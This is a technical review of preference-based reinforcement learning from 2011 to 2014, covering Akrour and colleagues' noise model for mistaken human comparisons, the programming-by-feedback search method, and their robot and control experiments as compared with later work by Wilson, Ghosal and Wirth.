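On their 2014 poster, Akrour and colleagues reported that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", and drew the lesson that the computer should trust people to a limited extent. The poster doesn't give the number of experts or mistakes. The experiments from 2011 to 2014 provide the following evidence about mistaken answers:

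| Experiment | Evaluator | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks in 2011 and 2012 | simulated | none |
| E-puck, 2013 | the authors | one described in detail, in five runs |
| MAY's grid world, 2013 | simulated | none |
| Grid world with varying noise, 2013 and 2014 | simulated | random, six combinations of $M_E$ and $M_A$ |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, 2014 | simulated | random, the same six combinations |
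| Riding a bicycle, 2014 | simulated | random, results plotted only for $M_E = M_A = 1$ |

The random mistakes were independent of each other and came from the same family of models that the learner used to interpret them. The learner's model of the evaluator therefore always had the right form, and could be wrong only about the amount of noise.

In the experiments, the learner could overestimate how error-prone the evaluator was, but never underestimate it. The simulated evaluator never errs at a difference of $M_E$ or more. If $M_A$ is at least as large, the learner considers every mistake she makes possible, so the likelihood of her true weights can't drop to zero. The experiments therefore left out the kind of mistake that the method can't recover from. With $M_E = 1$ and $M_A = 1/4$, the evaluator would still be wrong 20% of the time at a difference of 1/4 and 8% of the time at 1/2,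 and each of those mistakes would permanently rule out her true weights.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used a model of the Luce-Shepard type to test the effects of overestimating and underestimating a person's reliability. In simulated grid worlds, overestimating it seriously damaged the learned reward, while underestimating it did much less damage. They also proved that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed reliability increases. When there is no good estimate of reliability, they recommend erring on the low side.

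This result appears to be the opposite of what Akrour and colleagues found because the experiments measured different effects. When Ghosal and colleagues compared over- and underestimation, the program asked randomly chosen questions, so its estimate of the person's reliability couldn't make the questions harder. In the 2013 study the learner chose the questions, and underestimating the person led to worse ones. Both errors can therefore harm a learner that chooses its own questions, although overestimation is still more dangerous with Akrour's model because its effects can be permanent. Sebag and colleagues' conclusion in their 2013 slides, "a bit of care is helpful; not too much", seems about right, but their experiments tested only the "not too much" part.

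Measuring the evaluator's reliability first would help. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people four known reward functions to aim for and checking five answers for each. That takes 20 answers before the real training starts, which is a lot for a method that is supposed to need only a few dozen.

The experiments with random mistakes did not test systematic ones. If an evaluator consistently overlooked the time a robot spends stuck against a wall, her answers would be perfectly consistent with each other but would fit the wrong weights, and the learner would become more and more confident in those weights. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the program can't distinguish preferences that match the user's goal from ones that are merely consistent.

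Later studies suggest that this can be a serious problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can give worse results than not learning from her at all. Identifying the right type of irrationality helped a lot, even when the model of it was only approximate. Ghosal and colleagues were more optimistic about simple noise models. They found that these still help with biased people if the noise level comes from data, but they compared this with a default noise level, which is easier to improve on if it does more harm than good.

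The experiments also didn't test changing preferences, although these were one of the reasons for using a new δ for every answer. A new δ lets the learner treat an answer that no longer fits as a mistake. But the learner never discards old answers, so someone who changes her mind after 20 answers has to give enough new ones to outweigh those that conflict with her new preferences. If even one of the conflicting answers involved a difference of $M$ or more by her new standards, the learner has already ruled out the weights that match those standards.

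## 2014: programming by feedback

In June 2014, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Beijing, Akrour and colleagues presented their approach as a new way to write programs in general, and called it programming by feedback. A computer proposes solutions, a person compares them, and the computer uses her answers to look for a program that satisfies her. She never has to write a specification, supply an example or read any code. They tested it only on control problems: a grid world, a humanoid robot, a pole on a cart and a bicycle.

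On their conference poster, Akrour and colleagues divided the history of programming into three periods. In the 1970s, people specified what a program should do, and researchers worked on languages and theorem proving. In the 1990s, people could instead give examples and let machine learning find the rule. In the 2010s, programming also became interactive, as in Brochu's image galleries. In *Learning with the human in the loop*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015) explained that interaction is useful when nobody has an explicit specification, the goal is only partly defined, or the program's operating conditions keep changing.

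They compared writing a search query to translating into a foreign language, which requires knowing its vocabulary and grammar. They compared judging whether a result is relevant to the easier task of translating into your own language, where you can often guess from context. By the same reasoning, someone who can't write a reward function may still be able to judge a run.

Sebag (2014), in *Machine learning and the expert in the loop*, traced programming by feedback to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing estimated the brain's capacity at $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits and his own output at about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one person would need more than 27,000 years to write even $10^{10}$ digits, so Turing wanted a faster method. One of his suggestions was a machine with one input for pleasure or reward and another for pain or punishment. In Sebag's version, nobody needs to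 debug a program "if you can just say: No!", because the person gives feedback with "it's better" as the pleasure signal and "it's worse" as the pain signal.

That is a little too optimistic, because a programmer who finds a bug knows which part of the program to change, while a computer given a "no" learns only that one run was worse than another.

### Less expertise, more autonomy

Akrour and colleagues ranked the methods by the expertise they require and also by autonomy, meaning how much the machine works out for itself. Sebag and colleagues later added the last row of this table.

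| Method | What the person provides | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | a reward for every state | the best policy for those rewards |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | a human demonstration | a copy or variation of it, or the preferences behind it |
| Co-active learning | corrections to the machine's attempts | her preferences, and a behavior that suits them |
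| Preference-based policy learning | comparisons | her preferences, and which attempts to show her |
| Programming by feedback | comparisons, some of them wrong | the same, with an allowance for her mistakes |

Programming by feedback requires less from the person than co-active learning does, so it depends heavily on the machine's search. In co-active learning, the person might respond to a list of search results by moving a better one up. Such corrections guide the machine's search and make it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. If the person can only compare two bad runs, the machine has to find a better one by itself. Akrour and colleagues had already proposed the noise model in 2013, and the main addition in 2014 was a new way to search for the next demonstration.

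### What the computer searches and what the evaluator sees

The framework names two spaces already present in APRIL. The solution space $X$ contains the programs, for example all settings of a neural network's weights. The demonstration space $Y$ contains what the evaluator can see, described by vectors like the 2011 histograms. Running a program $x$ produces a demonstration $u = \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is random and need not be continuous.

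Sebag and colleagues required the demonstration space to be simple, so that the learner can estimate the evaluator's preferences from a few answers, and the solution space to be rich enough to contain a good program. These requirements would conflict in a single space. The bicycle controller below, for example, has 210 network weights, far too many to learn preferences about directly from 15 comparisons.

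Akrour and colleagues distinguish two ways to ask for a comparison. In the oblivious setting, the evaluator sees two new demonstrations each time and can forget them afterward. In the non-oblivious setting, already used in APRIL, she sees one new demonstration and compares it with her memory of the best so far. Fifteen answers require 30 demonstrations in the oblivious setting and 16 in the non-oblivious setting. Akrour and colleagues considered the non-oblivious setting less demanding for the user and used it in all the 2014 experiments.

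It also simplifies the search, because the computer has to find only one new program at a time. Akrour and colleagues argued that the loss compared with the best possible pair is limited, because the best demonstration so far has a high expected utility, but they left proving a bound for future work. As in the APRIL example with scores of 10 and 0, the loss can be large when the best run so far is poor, which is normal early in training.

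### Turning the search into ordinary reinforcement learning

As in APRIL, the computer looks for a demonstration $u$ with a high expected utility of selection, $\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w[\max(w \cdot u,\ w \cdot u_t)]$, where $u_t$ is the best demonstration so far. As in 2013, it treats the next answer as certain to be correct when choosing the demonstration.

Ideally, the computer would find the program with the highest average EUS over all its possible runs, $\mathbb{E}_\Phi[\mathrm{EUS}(\Phi(x))]$. This is awkward because the computer would have to estimate each candidate's average from many runs, so Akrour and colleagues maximized the EUS of the program's average run, $\bar u(x) = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(x)]$, instead.

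The replacement can never be too high. For any fixed $w$, the larger of two numbers is at least as large as each of them, and this remains true after averaging over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Phi\left[\max(w \cdot \Phi(x),\ w \cdot u_t)\right] \ \ge\ \max\left(w \cdot \bar u(x),\ w \cdot u_t\right).$$

Averaging both sides over $w$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\Phi[\mathrm{EUS}(\Phi(x))] \ge \mathrm{EUS}(\bar u(x))$. The two sides are equal if, under each $w$, either all of the program's runs beat the best so far or none do. The gap is largest for erratic programs, so the lower bound removes the advantage APRIL gave them, but it doesn't penalize them. If the best so far scores 5, a program that scores 9 or 1 with equal probability gets the same value as one that always scores 5. *Programming by Feedback* leaves accounting for variance to future work, as a constraint or a second objective.

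Even with the average run, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't maximize EUS directly. They can find the best program for one weight vector, because $w \cdot \bar u(x)$ is just the return when each feature earns a reward equal to its weight. EUS averages over many weight vectors and includes a maximum. Akrour and colleagues got around this by solving a series of ordinary problems:

1. Draw one weight vector $w_0$ at random according to its probability, and find the program $x_1$ that maximizes $w_0 \cdot \bar u(x)$.
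2. Take all the weight vectors under which the average run of $x_1$ beats the best so far, and compute their average.
3. Find the program $x_2$ with the highest score under that average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new program until the program no longer changes.
5. Start again from other random draws, and show the evaluator the result with the highest EUS.

This lets the computer ignore the weights under which the evaluator would reject the new program. If her true weights favor the best program so far, she will keep that program, so the new one only has to be good under the weights that favor it.

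The three runs from the APRIL example can illustrate this if we treat them as the average runs of three new policies. The best so far scores 5 under each of three equally likely weight vectors. Policy A scores 6, 6 and 4, policy B scores 9, 2 and 2, and policy C scores 5.1, 4.9 and 4.9. The search covers only these three new policies.

| First draw | Best policy for it | Weights that prefer this policy to the best so far | Best policy for their average | Final EUS |
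|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | B | $w_1$ | B | 6.33 |
| $w_2$ | A | $w_1$, $w_2$ | A | 5.67 |
| $w_3$ | C | $w_1$ | B | 6.33 |

Starting from $w_3$, the search first picks C, which has an EUS of only 5.03. C beats the best behavior so far only under $w_1$, where B is much better than C, so the next step switches to B. The search needs restarts because it can get stuck. Starting from $w_2$, it stays on A, which scores 6 under the average of $w_1$ and $w_2$ while B scores 5.5, even though B has a higher EUS.

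### Why EUS can't fall

Let $W_i$ be the set of weight vectors that prefer $\bar u_i$, the average run of the current program, to the best so far. We can split the EUS of that run into two parts:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\bar u_i) = \int_{W_i} w \cdot \bar u_i\, dp(w) + \int_{W \setminus W_i} w \cdot u_t\, dp(w).$$

The next program maximizes the first part, because averaging the vectors in $W_i$ and taking the best program for that average is the same as maximizing $\int_{W_i} w \cdot \bar u(x)\, dp(w)$. Replacing $\bar u_i$ with $\bar u_{i+1}$ there can't lower the total:

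$$\mathrm{EUS}(\bar u_i) \ \le\ \int_{W_i} w \cdot \bar u_{i+1}\, dp(w) + \int_{W \setminus W_i} w \cdot u_t\, dp(w).$$

The right-hand side still assigns the new run to the weight vectors that preferred the old one. Some of them may like the best so far better than the new run, and some of the others may now prefer the new run. Letting each vector pick its favorite can only raise the total, which then becomes the new EUS:

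$$\int_{W_i} w \cdot \bar u_{i+1}\, dp(w) + \int_{W \setminus W_i} w \cdot u_t\, dp(w) \ \le\ \int_W \max(w \cdot \bar u_{i+1},\ w \cdot u_t)\, dp(w) = \mathrm{EUS}(\bar u_{i+1}).$$

The proof holds even with an imperfect solver, as long as the new program scores at least as high as the old one under the new average weights. A solver that starts from scratch at each step could return a lower-scoring program, but the computer can prevent that by keeping the old program as a candidate.

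Akrour and colleagues found that the search reached a local optimum in fewer than ten steps, and they used ten restarts. The computer therefore solved up to about 100 reinforcement learning problems before each question to the evaluator. On these small problems, the computation took less than a minute per training run, or ten minutes for the humanoid. This much computation would be a serious obstacle with large neural networks. In 2024 Akrour described solving even one such problem between questions as challenging for deep reinforcement learning.

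### Choosing a solver

Because each step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the computer can use whichever solver suits the task. Akrour and colleagues used three.

They used policy iteration for the grid world. The algorithm calculates the value of every state under the current policy, changes the action in each state to the one with the best expected result, and repeats. It needs a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, which they estimated from 1,000 random actions.

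A table doesn't work for a pole that can lean at any angle, so they used least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) instead. LSPI follows the same two steps but approximates the value of each action with a weighted sum of features. It fits the weights to a fixed set of recorded transitions, so it doesn't need a simulator.

For the bicycle, "Programming by Feedback" used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that APRIL had been compared with in 2012. This method is practical mainly with a simulator, because every variation that CMA-ES tries has to be run on the robot or in simulation.

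Akrour and colleagues had first tried LSPI on the bicycle, in preliminary experiments, but it failed to produce a decent controller from the learned utility. They attribute this to LSPI minimizing the mean squared error of its value estimates, while the quality of the resulting policy depends on the largest error. The mean squared error can be small even if the estimates are badly wrong in a few states. This explanation is plausible for a bicycle, since one wrong action at a critical angle may be enough to make it fall. But they did not test the explanation, and LSPI worked well with a learned utility on the pole.

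*Direct Value Learning* (Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag, 2014), a follow-up from the same group, did not need accurate values, because choosing between actions only requires ranking the resulting states correctly. The group let a random controller ride the bicycle from random starting positions and assumed that each state was worse than the one before. Given a model of how the bicycle moves, twenty such sequences of five states were enough to keep it upright for over 30,000 steps in all 100 runs.

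This is consistent with the explanation for LSPI's failure but doesn't prove it. In the bicycle experiment, the only information about the goal came from the assumption that random steering makes things worse, and nobody had to compare any runs.

### The humanoid, the pole and the bicycle

Apart from the grid world, which repeated the 2013 study of mistaken answers, the experiments had the following setup.

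| | Nao humanoid | Pole on a cart | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reach a target state, such as a raised hand | keep the pole balanced | keep the bicycle upright |
| State | one of 13 or 20 | angle and angular velocity | angle and angular velocity of the bicycle and of the handlebars |
| Actions | 3 | 3 | torque on the handlebars and displacement of the rider, both continuous |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | 1,000 random transitions | 33,000 transitions | simulator |
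| Length of a demonstration | 10 steps | 3,000 steps | up to 30,000 steps |
| Training runs averaged | 5 | 48 | 21 |
| Answers needed | 10 with 13 states, 24 with 20 | 2 | 15 |

Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran, always started from the same state. In two talks, Sebag and colleagues reported slightly more answers than in the paper, 12 and 25.

Adding seven states more than doubled the number of answers. One likely reason is the distance to the target. With 13 states, the robot could reach the target in five actions and had five left. With 20 states, it needed ten actions, so it could reach the target only at the end of a demonstration. A successful run then looked almost the same as a near miss in a representation based on the time spent in each state.

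Akrour and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program compared the Nao's runs, or what noise bound they used. They concluded that people can teach a robot simple behaviors in a matter of minutes. Either way, the experiment shows that the search works on real hardware, but it is evidence about human teaching only if a person gave the answers. In that case, it was their second success with a physical robot and a human evaluator, after the e-puck.

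The robot also had to learn how its actions worked, which it did from the 1,000 random transitions. These involved as much movement as 100 demonstrations, but nobody had to watch them. With 13 states and three actions, they provide about 26 examples of each combination of state and action. The 2011 experiments allowed up to 1,000 sensorimotor states, and with that many states, 1,000 transitions would leave most combinations untried.

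In the pole experiment, the learner described each run by nine features. Each feature was a bell-shaped region of the possible angles and speeds, and its value was the discounted time the pole spent in or near that region. The simulated evaluator preferred the run that lasted longer, but made random mistakes.

Two answers were enough on average for all six combinations of the evaluator's actual noise and the noise the learner assumed. The learner correctly gave the highest weight to the region closest to the balanced position.

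This task may have been too easy to test either claim well. One of the nine features nearly coincides with the goal, so the learner only has to discover that this feature is good. The vertical axis of the published curves starts at 0.65, which suggests that even the first policies kept the pole balanced for most of the demonstration. The noise made no difference, but the learner might not have needed to correct any mistakes, because a pole that falls immediately is so much worse than one that stays up that even an unreliable evaluator would usually rank them correctly.

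In the bicycle problem, the controller was a neural network with four inputs, 29 hidden neurons and two outputs. With most controllers, the bicycle either fell within 300 steps or stayed up for all 30,000. The hidden score was 1 minus the squared angle of the bicycle, averaged over the demonstration. The simulated evaluator made random mistakes, and the learner solved the problem after 15 answers on average.

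This is stronger evidence than the pole experiment because the search had to find good values for 210 weights. It supports separating the two spaces, since the number of answers needed depends on what the evaluator's preferences are about, and the computer can do the rest in the simulator.

The evidence about noise is less clear. Akrour and colleagues call the setting $M_E = M_A = 1$ "low noise" in the paper, on the poster and in later talks. In the grid world, however, 1 was the highest of the three noise levels, and they state there that a higher value means a less competent user. Both descriptions could be correct, because $M$ is measured in units of utility. If two bicycle runs often differ in utility by much more than 1, an evaluator with $M = 1$ rarely makes a mistake. But they don't give the scale of the bicycle's features, so "low noise" could also be an error.

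"Programming by Feedback" also reports that the results "gracefully degrade as the noise increases," but the only published curve is for $M_E = M_A = 1$, so there is nothing to compare it with. The bicycle experiment shows that the method can handle one level of noise, but it's unclear whether that level was low or high.

### Akrour's thesis and the unsolved problems

Akrour defended his thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), on September 30, 2014, almost four years after starting it. The committee included Johannes Fürnkranz, one of the researchers behind the other preference-based method of 2011, and Paolo Viappiani, whose theorem had justified the use of EUS. Akrour then went to the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to his profile there, *Riad Akrour*, the research was meant to let untrained users teach robots by reducing their role "to that of a mere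 critic".

The 2014 paper names two problems that this leaves unsolved. The first is that poor demonstrations and careless answers can reinforce each other during the first few queries, as in the grid world. The second is that comparisons can become unreliable again at the end of training, when all the runs are good.

Akrour was still working on this twelve years later. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) keeps a population of different policies, partly so that the evaluator can compare clearly distinguishable behaviors. The paper reports that existing methods perform substantially worse when evaluators make mistakes on similar runs, and that its own method is considerably more robust.

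The other problem, which Akrour and colleagues had raised in 2011, is that the computer can't identify which part of a long run the evaluator disliked. Bradley Knox's TAMER system avoided this by applying a person's feedback only to the robot's last few actions.

In 2014, Akrour and colleagues still hoped to identify which parts of a run were responsible for the user's preference. They now also wanted the robot to use those parts to ask questions, such as whether the user disliked its dancing or its running. To do that, the robot would have to divide its log into pieces that a person would recognize, but the vectors it uses to learn preferences don't keep the order of events.

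## How few answers were needed: the results of 2011 to 2014 compared

In 2011 Akrour and colleagues hoped to train robots with a few dozen to a couple of hundred answers, and by 2014 they needed only two on one task. But the learners also had other information, which varied a lot from task to task.

| Task | Answers needed | Evaluator | Repetitions averaged | Length of behavior vector | What else the learner had |
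|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, 2011 | about 30 demonstrations | program | 41 | 16 | every possible histogram |
| Maze, 2011 | 39 demonstrations | program | 41 | under 1,000 | 70 unseen robot runs per demonstration |
| Two robots, 2011 | a tenth as many as without a learned score | program | 41 | under 1,000 | 35 unseen trials per demonstration |
| Cancer treatment, 2012 | about 15 | program | 101 | not stated | simulator, 11 runs per candidate policy |
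| Mountain car, 2012 | about 15 | program | 101 | not stated | simulator |
| E-puck, 2013 | 5 | the authors | 5 | 16 | hand-defined states, table of transition probabilities |
| MAY's 5×5 grid, 2013 | 60, with a quarter of repetitions still failing | program | 41 | 25 | the cells as ready-made states |
| 5×5 grid with mistakes, 2013 and 2014 | 30 | program that errs | 21 | 25 | 1,000 sampled transitions |
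| Nao, 2014 | 10 or 24 | not stated | 5 | 13 or 20 | 1,000 sampled transitions |
| Pole on a cart, 2014 | 2 | program that errs | 48 | 9 | hand-chosen features, 33,000 sampled transitions |
| Bicycle, 2014 | 15 | program that errs | 21 | about 20 | simulator |

These counts don't all measure the same thing. The maze count stops when a robot first reaches the goal, while the counts for the two 2012 tasks stop when APRIL matches inverse reinforcement learning. If the evaluator only compares each new run with the best so far, 39 demonstrations require 38 answers. The length of the bicycle's vector is inferred from Akrour and colleagues' statement that they had a fifth as many parameters to learn as a competing method, which had 100.

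The e-puck trial is the only one in which the answers certainly came from people, who gave them in five short training sessions. The two answers for the pole came from a program that had the exact duration of each run.

### The robot runs that nobody watches

In the maze, the robot made about 70 unseen runs of 2,000 steps for each demonstration. The first two demonstrations came from a separate search, so the total for the other 37 is

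$$37 \times 70 = 2{,}590 \text{ runs}, \qquad 2{,}590 \times 2{,}000 \approx 5.2 \text{ million steps}.$$

The separate search lasted 20 generations, which adds at least 140 runs. If a real robot took ten steps per second, the 2,590 runs would take six days of nonstop driving. The evaluator would spend a little over two hours watching.

Expert-Only, the version without a learned score, needed 140 demonstrations but no runs that the evaluator did not see, because she judged every policy. The learned score therefore saved about 100 demonstrations but required roughly 2,600 extra robot runs, or 26 for each demonstration saved. Per robot run, the score was a much worse guide than the evaluator, and it was useful only because a robot can apply it without her.

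Akrour and colleagues called the method "simulator-free". The learner needs no model of the world, but without a simulator, a real robot would have to carry out every run. The runs would drain its battery and wear out its motors, and something would have to return it to the start 2,590 times, because the histogram depends on where a run begins.

A swarm of ten robots could share the work and finish in about 14 hours instead of six days. However, the manufacturing differences that make simulators unreliable for swarms would also make one robot's log a less reliable guide to another's behavior.

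No physical experiment tested this approach, because the learners for the e-puck and the Nao could compute promising policies from transition tables. For the bicycle, the 2014 method again relied on a simulator. CMA-ES tries 20 policies per generation by default for a policy with 210 weights, and the program solved up to 100 optimization problems before each question. Even at one generation per problem, that would be up to 2,000 simulated rides between two answers.

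The counts also leave out tuning. Akrour and colleagues chose one constant of the 2011 method by experiment, and each learner had other settings, such as the clustering precision ε or the noise bound $M$. Trying different settings takes no human effort with a simulated evaluator, but a person would have to give a new set of answers for each attempt.

### What two answers can decide

There are at most $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ yes-or-no answers, so the learner can end up with at most $2^n$ different policies if everything else stays the same, including the program's random draws. This is true even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

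For comparison, the last column of this table gives the smallest number of correct answers that is always enough to pick out one state or feature as the goal. For $k$ possibilities, this is $\log_2 k$, rounded up.

| Task | Answers used | Possible sequences of answers | Answers needed to pick out one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 9 features | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| E-puck, 16 states | 5 | 32, or 243 with "neither" | 4 |
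| Nao, 13 states | 10 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 | 17 million | 5 |
| 5×5 grid, 25 states | 30 | 1.1 billion | 5 |
| Bicycle, about 20 features | 15 | 32,768 | 5 |

The pole learner could choose among only four controllers, which isn't enough to pick out one of its nine features, so most of the solution must have come from elsewhere. One feature almost coincided with the balanced position, the 33,000 transitions contained information about the physics, and least-squares policy iteration turned any reasonable score into a controller.

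The e-puck had 153 billion possible policies, and identifying one would take 38 yes-or-no answers. Five answers were enough because the learner mainly had to identify which of 16 situations the evaluator wanted. It could then use the transition table to compute how to reach it.

Mistakes reduce the information further. An answer that is wrong with probability $p$ carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

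bits. For $p = 0.2$ this is 0.28 bits, so two such answers would together carry little more than half a bit.

The pole result can still be right, because many different controllers can balance a pole and the learner needs only one of them. It also doesn't need to learn the evaluator's exact weights, since a wide range of weights can lead to the same policy. The evaluator contributed only two bits, but that is no objection, because the researchers wanted the machine to do most of the work.

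But each control task had a single fixed goal, so the result doesn't show that two answers would be enough if the learner had to be ready for any of nine goals. A designer who knew the goal could have built it in and asked no questions. Measuring how much the answers contribute would require keeping the features and the solver the same while varying what the evaluator wants. Akrour and colleagues did this only in their artificial test in 2012, where they drew the hidden weights at random for each repetition.

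On the grid and the Nao, by contrast, the learner used up to six times as many answers as it takes to identify one state. Some of the difference was unavoidable, because the learner had to estimate a weight for every state, and an answer it can largely predict gives less than one bit of information. Still, a better representation or better questions might have reduced the number considerably.

### Missing and weak comparisons

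APRIL was supposed to reduce the number of answers by choosing demonstrations more carefully. Akrour and colleagues compared its selection rule with random choice only in the artificial test, where the program picked from a fixed list of vectors and didn't have to search for a policy. They didn't run mountain car or cancer treatment with random demonstrations or with the selection rule from 2011, so the results on these two control tasks show that the whole system works, but not how much the new selection rule contributed.

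They did compare APRIL with CMA-ES, but CMA-ES had little chance of doing well because it draws its first generation at random around a starting point and only then begins to adapt. Its standard population size for $n$ parameters is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$, so the first generation has 14 candidates for mountain car's 37 parameters and 21 for cancer treatment's 397.

The plots measure progress by the number of runs shown to the evaluator. After 15 runs, CMA-ES had completed one generation on mountain car and none on cancer treatment, so its search had been essentially random until then. Its failure to keep up with APRIL shows that good policies are rare among random ones, but it is weak evidence that APRIL uses the answers well. Expert-Only was a fairer comparison in 2011, because it had only seven policies per generation and 140 demonstrations in which to improve.

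Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did test random queries on control tasks in their 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their evaluator, also a program, compared two short clips that started from the same state. The learner used the answers to estimate the policy's parameters directly. It chose its questions either by showing clips from two plausible policies that behaved differently or by picking the pair whose answer would most change the probabilities it assigned to different policies.

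On mountain car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 carefully selected ones. Careful selection also helped a lot with the pole. But it made little difference on the bicycle or on the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself into a handstand, where 25 random queries were enough.

Wilson and colleagues explain that many mountain car policies behave almost identically, so a random pair is often hard to tell apart. The bicycle clips started close to balance, where bad policies quickly look bad and good ones aren't rare. Random querying also picked policies without using any earlier answers, so the tenfold difference on mountain car may come partly from showing better policies, not only from asking better questions.

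It is therefore quite possible that APRIL's selection rule was very important on mountain car and that the 2014 rule saved hardly any answers on the bicycle. The 2014 experiments can't settle this, because Akrour and colleagues ran no competing method and no version with random queries. They compared their counts with those Wilson and colleagues had obtained.

### Two answers against fifteen

Akrour and colleagues reported that their method needed two answers for the pole and 15 for the bicycle, while Wilson and colleagues' method needed about 15 and about 20. But the experiments also differed in almost every other way.

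| | Pole, Akrour and colleagues | Pole, Wilson and colleagues | Bicycle, Akrour and colleagues | Bicycle, Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2 | about 15 | 15 | about 20 |
| State | angle and angular velocity of the pole | the same, plus the cart's velocity and how it changes | angles and angular velocities of bicycle and handlebars | the same |
| What the answers teach | weights of 9 features | 12 policy parameters | weights of about 20 features | 100 policy parameters |
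| How the learner finds a policy | least-squares policy iteration | sampling policy parameters | CMA-ES on a network with 210 weights | sampling policy parameters |
| Length of each run shown | 3,000 steps | 10 or 20 steps | up to 30,000 steps | 300 steps |
| Measure of success | share of time in balance | expected reward, with penalties for leaning and for leaving the middle | 1 minus the squared angle, averaged over the run | expected reward, with penalties for leaning and falling |

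The two pole tasks are different problems. In the version used by Wilson and colleagues, the cart also had to stay near the middle of its track, and an attempt ended if it left the permitted area. Their learner had only the four raw state variables, while the 2014 learner had nine hand-chosen features.

The simulated evaluators also used different standards. Akrour and colleagues' evaluator preferred the run in which the pole stayed up longer. Wilson and colleagues' evaluator compared both clips with a nearly optimal policy and preferred the one closer to what that policy would have done. Both evaluators made random mistakes, but their noise models differed.

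Akrour and colleagues say that 15 queries were needed to keep the pole balanced for more than 1,400 steps. Wilson and colleagues measure success by expected reward and don't give that figure in their text, so Akrour and colleagues probably estimated it from the curves.

For the bicycle, Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage to having fewer parameters to learn. This is plausible and fits their 2011 finding that learning a score on network weights barely worked. But the difference between 15 and about 20 answers is small, given that the action set, the solver, the length of the clips and the measure of success all changed too. It also can't be evidence that their questions were better, since random queries did nearly as well in Wilson and colleagues' own bicycle experiment.

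The comparison changes if one counts the steps the evaluator has to watch instead of the answers she gives. Two answers about the pole require three demonstrations, or up to 9,000 steps, while fifteen queries with two 20-step clips each require 600. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues' 20 queries used 40 clips totaling 12,000 steps, while a single successful ride in the 2014 experiment lasted 30,000. Wilson and colleagues estimate that 300 steps correspond to a few seconds of riding, so a complete ride would take several minutes. An evaluator could stop watching once the bicycle is clearly stable, but she would then be judging a short clip that she had chosen herself.

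However, short clips require a simulator that can start from the states worth showing, and someone who knows which states those are. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues add that the method needs a measure of how different two runs are, which is hard to define for many tasks and takes a lot of domain knowledge.

They also point out an advantage of starting both clips from the same state. If two runs start differently, the evaluator's preference may reflect the starting state rather than the policy, and they knew of no algorithm that could handle this. The 2011 task with two robots had this problem because the robots started from random positions. A policy could have won a comparison because its robots happened to start close together.

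### Tests in Darmstadt

The most direct check of the 2014 method came from Darmstadt, where Christian Wirth was writing a dissertation on preference-based reinforcement learning. The check was not entirely independent, because Wirth and his two examiners, Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Neumann, wrote the 2017 survey with Akrour.

Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the 2012 and 2014 methods among the most efficient then known and built a new learner on their ideas. It collects ten runs, asks for one comparison and updates its policy, limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one. It doesn't need a simulator or a table of transitions. Wirth used it to compare four ways of choosing which run to show against the best so far:

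- the run with the highest expected score
- the run whose comparison is hardest to predict
- the run with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS), as in Akrour's work
- the run whose answer would change the estimated weights the most

| Task | Result over 30 repetitions |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | no real difference; about five answers were usually enough |
| Acrobot | small differences, none of them significant |
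| 5×5 grid | EUS and largest expected change clearly ahead, but EUS sometimes had trouble converging |
| Swing-up task | only the hardest-to-predict rule and the largest-change rule quickly got past a plateau |

The grid result provides the evidence missing from the 2014 paper that EUS can do better on a control task than simply showing the run with the highest expected score. But Wirth concluded that EUS doesn't explore enough and recommended the rule based on expected change. In the swing-up task, the learner can reach some states only if its policy is already good, so it helps to ask questions whose benefits come later. EUS measures only the expected benefit after the next answer.

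Wirth tested EUS only as a way to choose among runs the learner had already collected. Akrour's program instead searches for a policy with a high EUS, and might find more useful runs that way. Wirth also compared the complete new learner with programming by feedback on two tasks.

The new learner did better on the grid, but the two learners may not have had equally reliable evaluators. All of the 2014 curves for this grid include mistakes by the evaluator, while Wirth studied mistakes in separate experiments.

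Wirth rebuilt the 2014 bicycle task, including its noise model, and obtained the original results from Akrour and colleagues. The new learner did better than programming by feedback in the median and upper quartile, but had trouble converging in the lower quartile, where programming by feedback did not. Wirth attributes this to the new learner showing runs that are more alike, which leads the evaluator to make more mistakes. This supports the idea from 2013 that the choice of demonstrations affects how often the evaluator errs. Wirth warned that the 2014 results came from only ten repetitions, although the 2014 paper gives the number as 21.

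The lower quartile matters because a person trains a robot once, not 21 times. An average of 15 answers is little help to someone whose robot still falls over after 40. By this measure, programming by feedback may have been the better of the two methods on the noisy bicycle, even though its typical result was worse.

Wirth also examined real human judgments, using chess games in which experts had marked how good a position was for each side. Wirth derived preferences between positions from these marks and checked them against a chess program's evaluation function. The preferences agreed with the function 61% to 69% of the time when the positions had neighboring grades, and 83% of the time when one position was decisively won and the other decisively lost.

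The chess program's evaluation isn't always correct, so not every disagreement is a human mistake. Still, the pattern only partly fits the 2013 noise model. Agreement rises with the difference between the positions, but 17% of the human judgments differed from the program's even at the extremes, whereas the model allows no mistakes above the noise bound $M$.

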